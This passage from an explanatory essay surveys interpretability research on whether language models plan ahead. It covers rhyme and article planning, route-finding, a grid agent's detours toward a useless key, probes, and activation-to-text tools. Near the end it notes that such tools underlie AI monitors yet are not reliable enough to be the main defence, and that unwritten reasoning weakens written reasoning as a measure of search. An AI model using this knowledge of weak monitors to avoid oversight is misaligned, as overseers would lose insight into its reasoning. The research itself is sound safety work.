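The number of candidates is also uncertain, because the method would miss any word for which the imitation has no feature. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the imitation missed the planned words or the model didn't plan. Across all the tasks they tried, the method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of prompts, and even those accounts covered only a small part of the computation. The method also takes as given which positions the model draws information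 from, so it can't explain why the model uses those positions.

Asking the model how it works would not supply the missing evidence, because its answer may not describe what it computed. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude wrote that it had carried the one, but its features showed one pathway estimating the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

### Planning the word and planning the way to it

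A probe can predict later words that a model hasn't planned, as with a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore set two conditions for planning:

- Forward planning: a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

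In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin might form at the word "Texas" and later produce the city's name. That would be forward planning but probably not backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of backward planning is the choice between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on the word "accountant", which the model hasn't written yet. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but only the largest did as well on the "an" cases, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

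In the largest model, features for "accountant" strengthened features for "an". Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly written "a", multiplying the corresponding features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

The same interventions hardly changed the "a" cases, although about as many planning features were active there. The models seem to write "a" by default and to need the planned word only to write "an". Counting active planning features would therefore suggest equal amounts of planning in both cases, but the interventions show that the article depends on those features mainly when it is "an".

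A similar test used subtraction. After a sentence saying that there were five dogs and four of them left, the model had to write "there is 1". Smaller models could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb before it, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

The models showed much less backward planning when writing couplets. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 first lines, and the largest model completed about 60% with a full rhyme. It usually began the second line with little planning. Features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry then made it attend to the first line's final sound and produce a matching word. This is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected in Claude.

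The researchers also suppressed the original rhyming sound at the end of the first line and strengthened a different one. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is forward planning, though of a sound rather than a particular word. The researchers then removed the last word from both the new second line and the original one, and had the model finish each while they kept strengthening the new sound. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for both lines, so the earlier words in the new line did little to make that rhyme more likely.

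The exceptions involved planning over a few words at most. In a small minority of couplets, the largest model had features for a particular word shortly before it wrote that word, such as "night" before "in the night". When the researchers strengthened such features while the model was continuing a children's story, it sometimes wrote the whole phrase that led to the word.

### Does planning grow with model size?

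The Qwen-3 results suggest that it does, and *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes to find a similar trend in three model families. If a model has settled on a rhyme by the line break, a probe should predict the rhyme more accurately there than at the first word of the new line. In the Gemma-3 family, this accuracy gap rose from 0.11 with 1 billion parameters to 0.38 with 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero in every model with up to 8 billion parameters, but clearly positive in the largest model of each family. The paper calls the representations detected by the probes only "planning-compatible".

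Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, using simpler tests than tracing features. There is probably no single size at which planning begins. A small model may represent a rhyme early enough to pass one test but fail a stricter test of whether the rest of the line leads up to it.

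Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn backward planning late because it is hard to implement. They found separate planning abilities rather than one general mechanism. Choosing an article and leading up to a rhyme need different mechanisms, so learning one doesn't help much with the other. Ordinary training on text may also provide little incentive to plan. If the model fails to predict "an", the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, which may reward planning more.

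None of this shows whether Claude's early choice of a rhyme is excess. Lindsey and colleagues measured whether the planned words changed the line, but not whether they improved it. The largest Qwen-3 model rhymes 60% of the time, mostly without choosing the word in advance, so rhyming that often doesn't require an early choice. But Claude's lines may rhyme more often or make better sense. A fairer test would suppress all the candidate words at the line break in many poems, let the model write the next line without a planned rhyme, and have readers compare those lines with its usual ones. If both sets rhymed and made sense equally often, the early choice would be unnecessary for those purposes.

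### How far ahead, and along how many routes?

A rhyme gives researchers one later word to look for. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead asked how much a model's processing of the prompt reveals about everything it writes afterwards. They trained small language models for specific tasks, then compressed all the activations from each prompt into one of a limited set of codes. They did the same for the model's final internal state before each later word, and measured how much the two codes shared:

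mutual information = sum over pairs of codes of p(a, b) × log2(p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)))

Here p(a, b) is how often codes a and b occur together, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each occurs overall. Knowing one code gives 1 bit of information about the other if each takes two values equally often and the two always match, and no information if they are unrelated.

How far ahead a model looks depends partly on the task. When the models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the prompt's code contained about five times as much information about the first word as about the tenth word after it. The models looked further ahead when they had to find a route through a graph. On short routes, the prompt's code contained more information about the second point along the way than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

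They also tested whether the models kept track of alternatives. Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy, which shared no intermediate points. For graphs the model solved, the researchers compared how much the prompt's code revealed about the correct route the model didn't take with how much it revealed about the decoy.

| Training | Route length | Graphs solved | Information about the unused route ÷ information about the decoy |
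| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predict the next word | short | 92% | 7.60 |
| Predict several words | short | 88% | 6.29 |
| Predict the next word | long | 60% | 1.45 |
| Predict several words | long | 85% | 1.82 |

The ratio was above 1 in every case, so the models contained more information about a correct route they didn't use than about the decoy. This doesn't show that they compared the two correct routes, because the ratio would also be above 1 if they computed all the connections at once, as the graph networks seem to do.

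The ratio also doesn't measure the amount of search. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only to compare results within one experiment, because its absolute value depends on the compression. With 16 possible codes, for example, it could never exceed 4 bits, however much the model had planned.

### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how a model moves through a grid to reach a goal. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller version of the OpenAI model discussed earlier, a text picture of a square grid with walls. The model reasons in writing and then chooses one move at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and compared its moves with the shortest routes.

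The model was less accurate on harder grids. On average, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route in the smallest grids, and 78.7% in the largest. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model's moves depend on the layout of the task rather than on a bias toward a particular direction.

The researchers had also tried hiding squares until the model came near them. The model then backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely about earlier ones. The researchers kept the whole grid visible in the main experiments, partly because they could not easily tell whether the model failed because it lacked the ability or because it pursued the goal weakly.

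### Detours to a useless key

In one version of the task, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Overall, about 3% of its moves were wrong, and three quarters of those took it towards the key.

Another version had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each, this difference could easily be due to chance.

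On the grid without a door, going out of the way for the key looks like excess, because the shortest route to the goal doesn't require it. In the case with two routes, taking the one with the key takes no extra steps, so the excess is an unnecessary preference for one route. The least committed successful policy would take each route half the time. If every run without the key took the other route, a split of 67.3% to 32.7% would differ from that policy by only about 0.09 bits.

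Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes interferes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt also explains what a key does, which may draw the model's attention to keys. In either case, a simple tendency to move towards keys would be enough to explain the behavior. The model wouldn't have to consider more routes than usual or search for ways to gain an advantage.

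A model that searched for the best route and also gave some value to keys could make the same detours. Researchers could test the explanation based on games by replacing the key with an unfamiliar object that does nothing. If the detours stopped, that would support the explanation.

### Reading the model's map

The model might also make a wrong move because it represents the grid incorrectly. Arghal and colleagues examined this representation by training probes on activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model begins to reason. Given these activations and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, or lay outside the grid.

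A small neural network used as a probe was correct about 70% of the time, and 75.7% of the time on 11 by 11 grids, where a linear probe reached only 39.1%. The decoded maps were blurred, marking several squares near the agent or the goal as containing it, and they showed walls less reliably. But the most likely square for the agent or the goal was less than two steps from the true one on average, even on the largest grids.

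The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

| Density of walls | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were correct on the decoded map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (open grid) | 100.0% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
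| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged across grid sizes, 58% of the wrong moves were correct on the map decoded from the model. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A detour on the real grid may be the shortest route on the model's map, so counting the extra steps as excess optimization would mistake an error in the map for a goal.

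The 58% probably overestimates how many mistakes the map causes, since some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. The real grid also predicts the model's moves better overall than the decoded map does (87% compared with 82.5%), so the decoded map leaves out information that the model uses. The decoded map explains the fewest mistakes in mazes, which is expected because it shows walls poorly.

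When the researchers allowed for several possible positions of the agent and the goal, the decoded maps agreed with more of the moves than the real grid did. They interpret this as planning under uncertainty about where things are. But allowing more positions also makes any move more likely to count as correct.

### Reading the model's next moves

A model can represent a map without having planned its moves, so Arghal and colleagues trained another probe to predict the model's next ten moves. The probe predicted all ten at once to prevent it from inferring later moves from its own earlier predictions. They tested it on activations from before and after the model's written reasoning.

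The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after the reasoning, compared with 41.5% before it. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning worked better, but the probe got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Accuracy in reading the map also fell after the reasoning, from 75% to 60%. The researchers suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations away from the wider grid and towards the next action.

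Random guesses among four directions would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so 7.3% is far above chance. But this baseline is easy to beat, because sensible routes often continue in the same direction. A probe that read only the rough direction of the goal would get some straight routes entirely right. The result shows that the activations contain information about several later moves, but not necessarily that the model stored them as a sequence.

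Larger probes did not consistently do better. Arghal and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the probe was not solving the grids itself.

They also tried activation patching, using grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Replacing activations in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the model's behaviour. Patching worked only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model named its move. Replacing them all at the text of the grid is close to showing the model a different grid, so it gives little evidence about where the map is. The information may be spread over many layers, or the model may not use the copy that the probes read. The researchers describe the patching as preliminary, and which representations cause the moves remains an open question.

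### From mechanisms to translations

Researchers have found candidate words, short plans and coarse maps in language models. Nobody has found a general search process that could take many kinds of goals and look for ways to reach them, or measured how much search these models perform. Even for the rhyme, where the evidence is clearest, researchers don't have a complete list of the words Claude considered.

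Tracing more of the computation might provide such a list, but this has proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly to understand networks' mechanisms completely, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months (Jack Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team also moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems (*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025).

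Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier. Lindsey says tools that do this are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic already runs, but they aren't reliable enough to be its main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two additional copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

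The researchers used the method, which converts activations into text and back, to study the carrot couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Claude 3.5 Haiku. The description at the line break again mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at the line break. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd, so it did not produce a fully coherent new plan.

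This method can find a plan without researchers having to guess its contents in advance, but its descriptions are a poor basis for counting options. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes include false details while getting the general subject right. For a text about a royal dynasty, the description might name a king the text never mentions. Similarly, a description that lists three possible rhymes could include one the model never represented.

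Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. The two copies first learn from summaries written by another Claude model. *how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the effect of wrong summaries, using Qwen2.5-7B. The tool tolerated some irrelevant statements. But when it started from entirely implausible ones, 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible, even though it reconstructed activations nearly as well as usual.

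Some researchers think that tracing mechanisms directly is still promising. Many believe that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which is why Lindsey and colleagues first had to train an imitation of the model with separate features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers who believe this misread the early evidence. In a well-known image network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in size or training data, at least 99% were. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, believes that researchers can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters.

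Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could look for candidate words and routes in the network itself, instead of in an imitation of it that misses some of them. They would still have to show which candidates the network compares, because a neuron that responds to "rabbit" may be active for many other reasons.

Finding such comparisons is becoming more important as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The length of a model's written reasoning is already a poor measure of how much it searches, and is likely to become a worse one.
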